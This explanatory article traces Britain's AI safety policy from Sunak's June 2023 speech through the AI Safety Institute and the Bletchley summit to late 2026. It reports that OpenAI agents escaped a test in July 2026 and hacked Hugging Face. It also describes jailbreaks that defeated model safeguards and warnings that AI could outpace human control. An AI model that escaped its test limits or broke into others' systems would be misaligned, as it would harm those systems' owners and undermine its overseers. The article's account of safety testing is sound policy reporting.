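# Rishi Sunak's 2023 bid to make Britain the home of AI safety regulation

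## What Sunak promised in June 2023, and why then

On 12 June 2023 Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, opened London Tech Week, an annual gathering of technology companies and investors. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) he said he wanted to make the United Kingdom "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation". Over the next three years Britain set up a state body that tests AI models and started a series of international summits on AI safety, but by autumn 2026 it had passed no law aimed at the most capable AI systems.

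Sunak, a Conservative and former chancellor (the British finance minister), took office in October 2022 and lost it at the July 2024 general election. Economic growth was one of his five declared priorities, and he courted technology companies as a source of it. In June 2023 he had in mind what his government came to call frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2023 these were mostly large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then write prose, answer questions and produce computer code. The best known was ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI had released in November 2022. Quartz's *UK PM Sunak warns against rush to regulate AI* described frontier systems in October 2023 as able to carry out a wide range of tasks but possibly containing unknown risks. Those unknown risks drew governments' attention, because a company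 could build such a model without knowing everything it could do.

### From the white paper to the extinction warning

Ten weeks before the speech, the UK Government's position was that Britain needed no new AI law for the time being. It set this out on 29 March in a white paper (a formal statement of policy plans), *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). The paper listed five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision. Existing regulators, such as the data protection and financial watchdogs, would apply the principles in their own fields. The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to legislate later to make regulators "have due regard" to them, but said they would drop that plan if the voluntary version worked.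 A central government team would look out for risks that fell between regulators, but there would be no new AI regulator.

That arrangement suits a bank that scores loan applications with AI, because the bank already has a regulator, but it is a much poorer fit for a company that trains a general-purpose model. The white paper acknowledged that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, but said in the same passage that it would be "premature" to take specific regulatory action on them. It did float one idea, a legal duty to report models above a certain size, measured by the computing power used to train them. It mentioned existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, in a box on risk assessment, as an example of a "high impact but low probability" danger for the central team to monitor.

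Sunak's language about AI changed in May, but his policy did not. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which his government regarded as the three most advanced AI developers. Their joint statement, in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), describes a discussion of risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* noted that Sunak had never publicly acknowledged such a danger before. At the meeting he defended the white paper, and the safety measures under discussion were voluntary. The companies agreed to work with the government's new Taskforce, a team of experts with £100 million in funding.

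Six days later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (the CAIS statement). It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The chief executives of the three companies at the Downing Street meeting, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total at more than 350. No leaders from Meta, the owner of Facebook, had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

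In *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, Sanchez-Graells (2023), a law professor at Bristol, thought that claims of existential danger had "jolted" the prime minister into action. The dates suggest a more gradual shift, since Sunak had put his name to the phrase "existential threats" before the CAIS statement appeared. But the statement gave him a public reason to hurry, and he began to use it within days. Sanchez-Graells also dismissed the warning, writing that experts were united in putting the risk of AI wiping out humanity "close to zero". The list of signatories, however, shows that experts were divided on the risk.

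### The Washington visit

Sunak took the subject to the United States the following week. On 7 June his office announced, in the UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, that Britain would hold the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn. The announcement refers to the experts' warning of the week before and names "frontier systems" among the risks the summit would consider. The next day he met President Joe Biden at the White House. Navy Times' *Biden and Sunak to focus on Ukraine, economy* (2023) described the meeting as a chance for the two leaders' most sustained talks so far.

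Sunak received an endorsement from Biden, who told reporters, "We're looking to Great Britain to lead that effort this fall" (*The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, 2023). Biden meant an effort to bring together a group of nations to work out how to deal with AI, and he did not mention a regulator in London.

Reporters had been hearing about a global AI watchdog for days before the official announcement. Eastern Mirror's *UK PM Rishi Sunak planning global AI watchdog* (2023) relayed a story in *The Times* that Downing Street was considering a global AI authority in London, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear watchdog in Vienna. Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* set out a three-part plan: the summit, an IAEA-like watchdog, and an international research body under CERN, the European physics laboratory. Of these, the official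 announcement included only the summit.

### The speech of 12 June

Sunak spent the first half of the speech on why technology companies should choose Britain. His reasons included taxes, visas, stock-market listing rules and the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's British arm. He then turned to AI, listed its benefits, and said that its "very pioneers" were warning of dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all". This was fairly clearly an allusion to the CAIS statement, though he did not name it. At the White House four days earlier, he had said that "the pioneers of artificial intelligence" had issued their warning "last week", which fits the statement's date.

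His plan had three strands, one of which was safety research in Britain. Sunak said that the Taskforce's £100 million was more than any other government was dedicating to AI safety, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The money was not new, and the government had first described the Taskforce's mission, in March, as securing "sovereign capabilities" and the broad adoption of safe and reliable models, which Sanchez-Graells took to mean a "British ChatGPT". Because the companies had promised "early or priority" access, they could keep their word by giving priority access to models already on sale. No law backed the commitment, so its worth depended on what the companies later chose to hand over.

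Sunak next argued that nations and companies had to cooperate because AI crosses borders. He said Britain would host a summit on AI safety, similar to the COP conferences on climate change. The sentence that follows, about the "geographical home", is the only one in the speech that contains the word "regulation".

The last strand of Sunak's plan was to use AI in public services, to save teachers hundreds of hours of lesson planning and help NHS patients get quicker diagnoses. He counted this as part of his "strategy for safe AI", along with £900 million for computing and £2.5 billion for quantum technology, though the public services plan has more to do with using AI than with making it safe.

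Sunak announced no bill and no regulator, but press reports still mentioned a regulator. Daly (2023), in *Sunak to pitch UK as ‘geographical home’ of AI regulation*, drew on remarks that Downing Street had released in advance and wrote that Sunak was positioning Britain as a potential home of a global regulator. Hughes (2023), in *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*, reported after the speech that the prime minister wanted Britain to host one. *UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift* (2023), from the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes the speech as a further step in domestic policy away from putting innovation first and towards greater regulation. That describes Sunak's tone fairly but overstates the change in policy, since the white paper's decision against early legislation still stood.

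After the speech Sunak sat on stage with Hassabis, who ran one of the companies that any such regulation would cover and also advised the government on AI. Hughes reported that when Sunak was asked whether he believed the risk was existential, he spoke first about jobs and about misuse by "bad actors". He then raised "capability overhang", meaning that a model may be able to do things its makers had not envisaged. He said this led to risks that "some would call existential" and others would compare with pandemics or nuclear war. He borrowed that comparison from the CAIS statement without quite adopting the statement's judgement.

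### What a "home" of regulation could mean

Sunak never defined the phrase, and it can bear at least four meanings.

- Britain could be the place where experts test the most capable models. This takes skilled staff, money and access to the models, which companies may grant by choice or because a law compels them.
- It could be the place where governments come to agree on the risks and on what to do about them. A host can issue the invitations, but the agreement depends on the guests.
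- It could be the place where binding rules are made, meaning duties on AI developers that are set in law and that someone can enforce. Parliament can do this without asking any other country, although it can only bind companies with some reason to care about the British market.
- It could be the seat of an international regulator, as Vienna is for the IAEA.

It makes sense to judge the bid on testing, agreement between governments and binding rules, because Britain could start work on all three itself. An international regulator could only follow from such an agreement, since other states would have to create it and give it powers, so a prime minister cannot fairly be blamed for failing to produce one alone.

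The speech dealt with those jobs unevenly. Sunak offered money and a promise of access for testing, and a summit to seek agreement. He used the word "regulation", which most people understand to mean binding rules, but he proposed none.

### Could a mid-sized country lead, and was it a sales pitch?

A reporter in Washington asked Sunak why other countries should listen to a "mid-size country" like Britain. According to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023), he replied that Britain was "the natural place to lead the conversation". He said it was the only country apart from the United States to have brought together the three leading companies in large language models, and that it had more AI expertise and talent than almost any other Western country except America.

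This is quite a good case for holding talks about AI in Britain, but a weaker one for regulating it there. DeepMind was based in London, the three chief executives had come to Downing Street, and Biden backed the summit the next day. But OpenAI and Anthropic were American companies and Google owned DeepMind, so the United States had much more power over all three than Britain did.

The European Union, which Britain had left in 2020, was close to completing its AI Act, a broad law on the subject. In *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, Hayward (2023) explained that the law mattered to Britain even outside the bloc, because the EU market is so large that companies may find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to keep separate, lighter practices for Britain. The EU and the United States also had a joint Trade and Technology Council, and Hayward reported that Britain had sought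 a similar arrangement with the White House and failed. He saw a danger that Britain would be squeezed between the two.

At the White House news conference, Sunak presented Britain's position outside the EU as an advantage, saying it gave the country "the freedom to regulate" technologies such as AI "more quickly and flexibly". Britain did have that freedom, but it would bring influence over the rules only if the government legislated, and in March his government had chosen to wait.

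In the International Business Times article *UK's 'Ambitious' Plan To Helm Global AI Regulation*, Amit Joshi of the business school IMD questioned whether one global approach would work for some Asian countries. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the CAIS statement, said in the same article that China's AI regulations were already far stricter than the West's.

The other suspicion was about motive. Sanchez-Graells argued that a country trying to catch up with American and Chinese AI companies had an interest in steering global standards to suit itself, and that the bid could be read as a calculated move to boost the British technology sector. He thought a government sincere about safety would not have sidelined harms that AI was already causing, such as algorithmic discrimination.

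The government's own documents give plenty of grounds for the suspicion. The UK Government's *PM urges tech leaders to grasp generational opportunities and challenges of AI* (2023), which previewed the speech, opens with the promise to make Britain the best place in the world to start, grow and invest in technology businesses. It closes with endorsements from the heads of companies including the property website Zoopla and the digital bank Monzo. The summit announcement of 7 June also included the news that Palantir, an American data company, would make Britain its European headquarters for AI. Reuters' *UK PM Sunak pitches Britain as future home for AI regulation* (2023) likewise reported the regulatory ambition as part of a pitch for London as a technology hub.

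Sunak presented leadership in AI and AI safety as a single project, telling the conference that "Leading on AI also means leading on AI safety." Most of what he announced that day was compatible with both aims, since AI companies lose little when a government pays for research or hosts a summit. The aims conflict when a law requires a company to delay or change a profitable model, and Sunak proposed no such law in the speech.

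## Testing the models: the Frontier AI Taskforce and the AI Safety Institute

Testing moved faster than any other part of Sunak's plan. On 18 June 2023, six days after the speech, the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair of the Taskforce. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and the Taskforce would have £100 million in initial funding. Most government teams sit several layers below a minister, so Hogarth had unusual freedom to act.

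Hogarth had founded Songkick, a concert-listings company, and the venture capital fund Plural. He had also co-written the *State of AI* report, an annual survey of the field, since 2018. In April 2023 he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* urging governments to slow the race towards what he called "God-like AI". Because he had invested in the industry, he agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models (large general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT) or tools for making them safe.

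The government modelled the Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, a small team under another venture capitalist, Kate Bingham, that secured Covid-19 vaccines for Britain in 2020. Ministers promised Hogarth "the same agility and delegated authority". Both taskforces had an outside chair and worked in a hurry, but their jobs were rather different. Vaccine makers wanted Bingham's orders, whereas AI companies had little commercial reason to show a government their unreleased models, so Hogarth needed staff whose opinion the companies would value.

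Hogarth hired researchers quickly. In his first progress report, on 7 September 2023, he put their combined experience of frontier AI at 50 years, and in his second, at the end of October, at 150. Combined experience can make a small team sound impressive and is a poor guide to its size. He also announced an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The September report introduced the name Frontier AI Taskforce. In June the government had wanted the team to "build UK capabilities in foundation models" alongside its safety research, but by the autumn safety was clearly its main job.

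### From Taskforce to institute

In late October Sunak announced that the Taskforce would become a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and he launched it at the Bletchley Park summit on 2 November. In *Starkest warnings about AI have come from those building it*, a newspaper article published that week, he wrote that AISI's staff would "carefully examine, evaluate, and test new types of AI" and share their conclusions with other countries and companies. His longer-term aim was to work with partner countries to ensure that AI systems were safe before release, which would require someone to stop unsafe systems as well as test them.

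*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding paper for AISI, stated that the institute was not a regulator and would not certify any model as safe. It argued that the ability to build powerful systems "outpaces our ability to make them safe" and that the first step was to understand what the systems could do. The dangers it listed included cyberattacks, chemical weapons, biased advice from chatbots and, in the view of some experts, a permanent loss of human control.

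On 14 February 2025 the Labour government that succeeded Sunak's renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a team to study criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The new focus moved the institute further from harms such as algorithmic discrimination, which Sanchez-Graells had in 2023 accused Sunak of sidelining.

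AISI continued to study loss of control after it was renamed. In a letter to Parliament about the renamed institute, Kyle cited a warning in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, led by Bengio, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. AISI staff also continued some work on AI's effects on society, including a large study of political persuasion.

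AISI began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Andy Burnham abolished soon after he became prime minister in July 2026. On 22 July, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. In September, Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026) specified that AISI was in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which also houses 10 Downing Street. The institute's website still named the old department at the end of November.

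The move brought AISI back close to the prime minister, where Hogarth had started. It also separated testing from other AI policy. Koopman reported that AI investment and infrastructure went to the business department, while a new AI Taskforce, unrelated to Hogarth's, would drive overall strategy. The same month, Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, gave up her full-time posts for personal reasons. She stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

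### What AISI does

AISI is best known for testing models before their release. A company gives AISI staff access to a model days or weeks before launch, and they assess how much it could help someone who wanted to cause harm. They set it tasks in areas such as biology and hacking, and compare the results with those of earlier models or human experts. They also try to bypass its safeguards, the training and filters meant to make it refuse dangerous requests. A successful bypass is called a jailbreak.

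To run such tests, AISI built a software framework called Inspect and released it for free in May 2024. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model tackles them (for example, whether it may run code or search the web), and a scorer that marks the result. Because these parts are separate, a tester can give the same tasks to many models, or see how much better one model does with more tools. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) found that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already used Inspect. It may be AISI's most lasting influence, because other testers can use it whether or not any company gives Britain access to its models.

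In December 2025 AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on tests of more than 30 models over two years. On hacking tasks suited to an apprentice, the models succeeded about half the time on average, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In every system they examined, the testers also found jailbreaks that worked across a wide range of harmful requests, although the attacks took far more effort against some newer models. Those figures are a year old, and models have improved greatly since.

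AISI needs no company's permission to test open-weight models once they are released, because their developers publish the numbers that make them work and anyone can download them. On its website, the AI Security Institute reports that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So when AISI finds a dangerous ability in a closed model before launch, the government may have only about half a year before a similar ability is free to download.

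In the persuasion study, published in *Science*, nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 language models about political issues. The researchers found that extra training and well-chosen instructions increased a model's persuasiveness more than its size did. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

By 2025 AISI had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that Bloomberg had called it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. More money is coming, though AISI's share is unclear. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) put the latest Budget's contribution at £500 million, which covers frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

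### Research body or regulator

AISI relies on voluntary access to models because it has no legal right to see them, and only new legislation could give it that right. The government chose to set up a research body rather than wait and create a regulator with powers to demand access and delay a launch.

Speed was one good reason to start without legislation. Hogarth's team became a working institute in under five months, whereas a bill would have needed consultation, drafting and many months in Parliament. In 2023 ministers would also have struggled to write a sensible testing duty into law, because hardly anyone in government knew how to test these models. AISI built that knowledge. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with drawing leading technical people into government for lower salaries than companies pay, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

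The other reason was trust. A company may share much more with a tester that helps it improve its safeguards than with one it expects to fine it, which it has reason to give only the legal minimum. OpenAI gave an example in September 2025, when it described AISI's work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The testers could use versions of the models without the usual refusals and see parts of the safety system that were hidden from customers. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, which its engineers used to make repairs. An inspector with statutory powers might have had difficulty getting that much access, at least without long legal disputes.

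However, companies choose which models AISI tests, how long it has to test them and what happens afterwards. Their control over what happens afterwards is probably the most serious weakness. If AISI finds a dangerous ability a week before launch, it can tell the developer and warn ministers, but it cannot postpone the launch. The public may not learn what the testers found either, because companies share models under confidentiality terms and AISI has often published results without naming the model.

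In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the break-in, in a letter of 4 September published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She also objected to Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, taking a lobbying job at Anthropic while he remained chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Her complaint was about ARIA, but AISI draws on the same small group of experts, many of whom move between government and the AI companies. This movement gives AISI much of its expertise but makes its independence harder to demonstrate.

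### How the companies kept their promise

The three companies had offered "early or priority access" in June 2023, which could be read as access before release. But Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had not let AISI test their models before launch. Google DeepMind had come closest. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Companies also worried that if they let one government test first, others would ask for the same.

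Things improved later that year. The United States had by then set up a similar institute, and on 1 April the two countries had agreed to work together on tests. In their first full joint exercise, the institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. In December the institutes published the results of a joint test of OpenAI's o1.

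The Claude test shows what voluntary access had achieved and what its limits were. Government scientists had examined a leading model before the public could use it, which is what most people had understood Sunak to promise. They found that publicly available jailbreaks defeated the built-in safeguards in most of the cases they tried. Anthropic alone decided to release the model, which it did on 22 October, and the institutes published their findings four weeks later, on 19 November. The evidence does not show that the release was a mistake, since the model's dangerous abilities were still limited.

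In 2025, AISI's access to models depended on the company. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly shared models before launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and, as *Time* reported in August, shared it with AISI only afterwards. Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its safety commitments, but Google said it was honouring them. Google had a fair defence because the June 2023 wording was loose.

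By 2026, pre-release access was normal enough that its absence made news. Kelly wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that AISI had "typically tested models before they're released publicly".

### September and October 2026: the White House steps in

The interruption that autumn came from the American government, which the 2023 promise had not covered. In September, Anthropic kept a new model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI, announcing that it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". It said it was working with the US government to widen access, including to international partners, as quickly as possible.

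On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Burnham met President Donald Trump at the United Nations in New York the same day. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September. Kelly counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

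A senior American official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and that the policy had been the same for every new frontier model. The security argument makes some sense, since a government will want to repair its own systems before more people have a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The claim about policy is harder to reconcile with AISI's record of testing models before release, unless earlier American reviews finished soon enough to leave the British time for their own tests.

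AISI could do little about it. Its director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that it had no access to Anthropic's model, and neither he nor his ministers had the legal power to require it. Once a model went on general sale, AISI's staff could presumably use it as any customer could, but that was too late to warn anyone before launch. They could not do even that with Mythos 5.1, which was available only to selected American organisations.

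On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the interruption may have lasted longer, especially for Mythos 5.1.

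The reversal allowed companies to share their models but did not require them to. Critics of voluntary access had mostly worried that companies would refuse. In this case at least one company complied with a request from its own government, and AISI had no right to access that it could invoke in response. A British law might have given AISI that right, though an American company facing conflicting demands from two governments could also have delayed its British launch.

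Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that AISI could no longer count on privileged access to models and should do more than pre-release testing. They wanted it to set requirements for private testing firms and to study neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. This work would be a sensible precaution against losing early access, but it would not replace that access, because outside researchers cannot measure the abilities of a model they have never seen.

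### The letter of 29 November 2026

Seven weeks after the reversal, AISI's directors gave its starkest public warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 29 November. Burnham read two passages from it the next day to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and then published the whole letter.

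*Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes the first passage, in which the directors wrote that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They said how far the process would go was "highly uncertain". In particular, they did not know whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

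In the second passage, they concluded, though they remained "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, potentially causing serious harm. They also warned that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted from this passage.

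Burnham spoke more strongly than his advisers had written. The Straits Times attributed the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" to the letter, but in Byrne's transcript Burnham adds those words himself between the two quotations. His office also said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". The directors' claim, as he read it out, was about what could happen, and they expressed doubt about it twice.

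Despite those doubts, the letter matters for judging AISI's independence, because the directors signed a public warning about how the companies build models even though they depend on those companies' goodwill. Burnham called AISI "a global asset" and credited Sunak with setting it up. He asked it to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offered its help to other countries and to AI companies that wanted independent evaluation, which remained voluntary.

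## Bringing governments together: the Bletchley Park summit and what followed

The summit Sunak announced in June took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. His government, as host, chose the guests and the subject, and critics objected to both.

### The guests and the subject

The government kept the meeting small. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), about 150 people from 28 countries and the European Union attended, including ministers, company heads, academics and civil society leaders. Agreement is easier to reach among 28 governments than among the 193 members of the United Nations, and British officials had less than five months to secure it.

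The drawback was that most countries were not represented. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries present. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, seemed aware of the problem when he announced a $100 million fund to help African countries benefit from AI. "If it was just Euro-Atlantic and China, we would miss stuff," he told reporters, according to Quartz.

Few heads of government came. Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only other leader from the G7, a group of rich democracies, to attend. Biden sent his vice-president, Kamala Harris. Two days before the summit, the G7 had published its own code of conduct for AI developers and Biden had issued an executive order on AI. According to the British Foreign Policy Group (BFPG 2023), a think tank, some commentators read the timing as a snub. The group thought they had missed the point, because Britain's achievement was to bring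 all the relevant parties together, including China.

Inviting China was the boldest choice. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, publicly urged him to withdraw the invitation, and other governments reportedly resisted it. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given a week before the summit, Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. A warning about frontier AI would have carried less weight without China, one of the two countries most likely to build it. China sent a vice-minister, and Britain limited the risk by leaving China out of the second day's agreement on testing.

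The government confined the summit largely to frontier AI. It argued that existing international bodies and national laws were better suited to problems such as bias and disinformation. The Council of Europe, for example, was already negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed work on the newest systems but pointed out that there was no agreed way to tell whether a model was "frontier". It also objected that concentrating on future systems meant ignoring evidence of harm from current ones.

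### What the governments agreed

On the first day, all 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which New Zealand joined in October 2024. In its best-known passage, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) recognises the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. Deliberate harm would come from misuse, particularly in cybersecurity and biotechnology, while unintentional harm could come from "issues of control", when a system does not act as people intend. The governments stopped short of the CAIS statement, as the declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", but both the United States and China endorsed its warning.

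The governments' commitments were modest compared with the warning. They agreed to identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them, and develop "respective risk-based policies", which could differ with national circumstances. They also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier safety and to meet again in 2024. The Declaration is a political statement that places no legal duty on any state or company and has no system for checking whether governments comply. A country could honour all of it without passing a law, as Britain did.

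On the second day, governments and AI companies reached an understanding on government testing of models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States, Britain and the EU, along with the companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. In its announcement, the UK government called this a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe.

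The Chair's Summary gives two different accounts of what the companies promised. In the introduction, countries and companies agree to "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". Further on, the companies agree only to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, and the countries commit "depending on their circumstances". Britain wrote both versions as chair, and neither was binding. The looser version better describes what happened next, since most of the leading companies still had not given AISI early access to their models by the following April.

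Some participants wanted to go further. Several suggested that voluntary commitments would need "a legal or regulatory footing in due course". Participants also proposed that certain models be presumed dangerous until their developers had proved them safe, and that governments test models early in training, well before there was a product to release. The summit left these ideas for later meetings.

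The summit's most durable product is probably an independent survey of the science of frontier AI risk, which the countries agreed to support. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, who was already advising the Taskforce, to chair it. The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023) presents the survey as a way to carry out the Declaration's promise of a shared evidence base. Sunak modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments but does not tell them what to do. A minister who wants to deny an AI risk now has to dispute a report that their own government helped to commission. Bengio's group published an interim version in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, and a second edition in February 2026.

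### The agency that never came

The report was also the closest Britain came in 2023 to hosting an international AI body. In June the press had written about a watchdog like the IAEA and a laboratory like CERN. That same month the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, called for a national laboratory that would work with companies and other countries on safe AI development. It also called for Britain and its allies to push for a UN framework.

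At Bletchley the governments chose to work "through existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" and founded no agency. Britain set up a national institute instead. The idea of an international laboratory remained mostly a proposal. In June 2024, *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024) included an essay on what a "CERN for AI" might do. The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025, a month after China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai.

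Britain could not have founded an international inspectorate alone, and in 2023 neither the United States nor China had shown any sign of wanting to admit inspectors. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) predicted that the summit would not deliver a new regulatory framework, but said the summit and AISI could be important first steps.

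### The complaint about present harms

On 30 October, more than 100 unions, campaign groups and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, organised the letter with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories saw the summit as a closed event that dwelt on remote existential risks, while the companies building AI systems helped to shape the rules. They said people were already losing their jobs because of algorithms, or being marked down for loans because of their postcodes, and had hardly any voice at Bletchley.

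The complaint about the subject and the complaint about the companies are separate, and a person could accept one without the other. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) develops the second with some care. It argues that rules are unlikely to work unless the technology companies accept them, but that the companies' influence also draws attention away from misinformation, copyright and threats to democracy. It adds that vague long-term risks are easier for rival countries to unite around, and better for share prices. This is partly convincing, since no government at Bletchley had to give anything up to agree that catastrophe would be bad. It is less convincing as an explanation of the whole agenda, because the testing plan was aimed at the companies' most valuable products, and many of the scientists who had warned about extinction had no shares to protect.

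The American government had some sympathy with the letter. In a speech in London on the first day of the summit, Harris described an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

The British government replied that civil society and academia were among the guests, and that the summit was meant to produce action on a specific problem. Ministers later told MPs, in a statement published by the UK Parliament, that they had gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders before the summit. The Royal Society, the British Academy and others had hosted discussions. This partly answers the charge that the government did not listen, but taking part in a preparatory event does not give people a role in negotiating the text.

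The summit's documents acknowledge that present harms are serious but propose little action on them. In the Declaration, governments recognised "significant risks" in areas of daily life such as housing, employment, education and justice. They also affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of addressing matters including fairness, privacy and bias. But the agenda at the end of the Declaration is about frontier AI. The Chair's Summary records participants' calls for present harms to receive the same energy and urgency as frontier risks, and a suggestion that present harms might themselves threaten democracy and human rights. The work that Britain led afterwards, the testing and the Bengio report, still focused mainly on frontier AI.

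Three years on, "remote" looks like the weakest word in the letter's case, because OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems in July 2026. The letter's objection about who attended has held up better.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Before the Bletchley summit ended, South Korea and France had agreed to host the next two. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the American think tank CSIS, noted that Britain had had considerable freedom to fit the agenda to its national goals, and that the new hosts would soon have the same opportunity. France in particular went on to fit its summit's agenda to its own goals.

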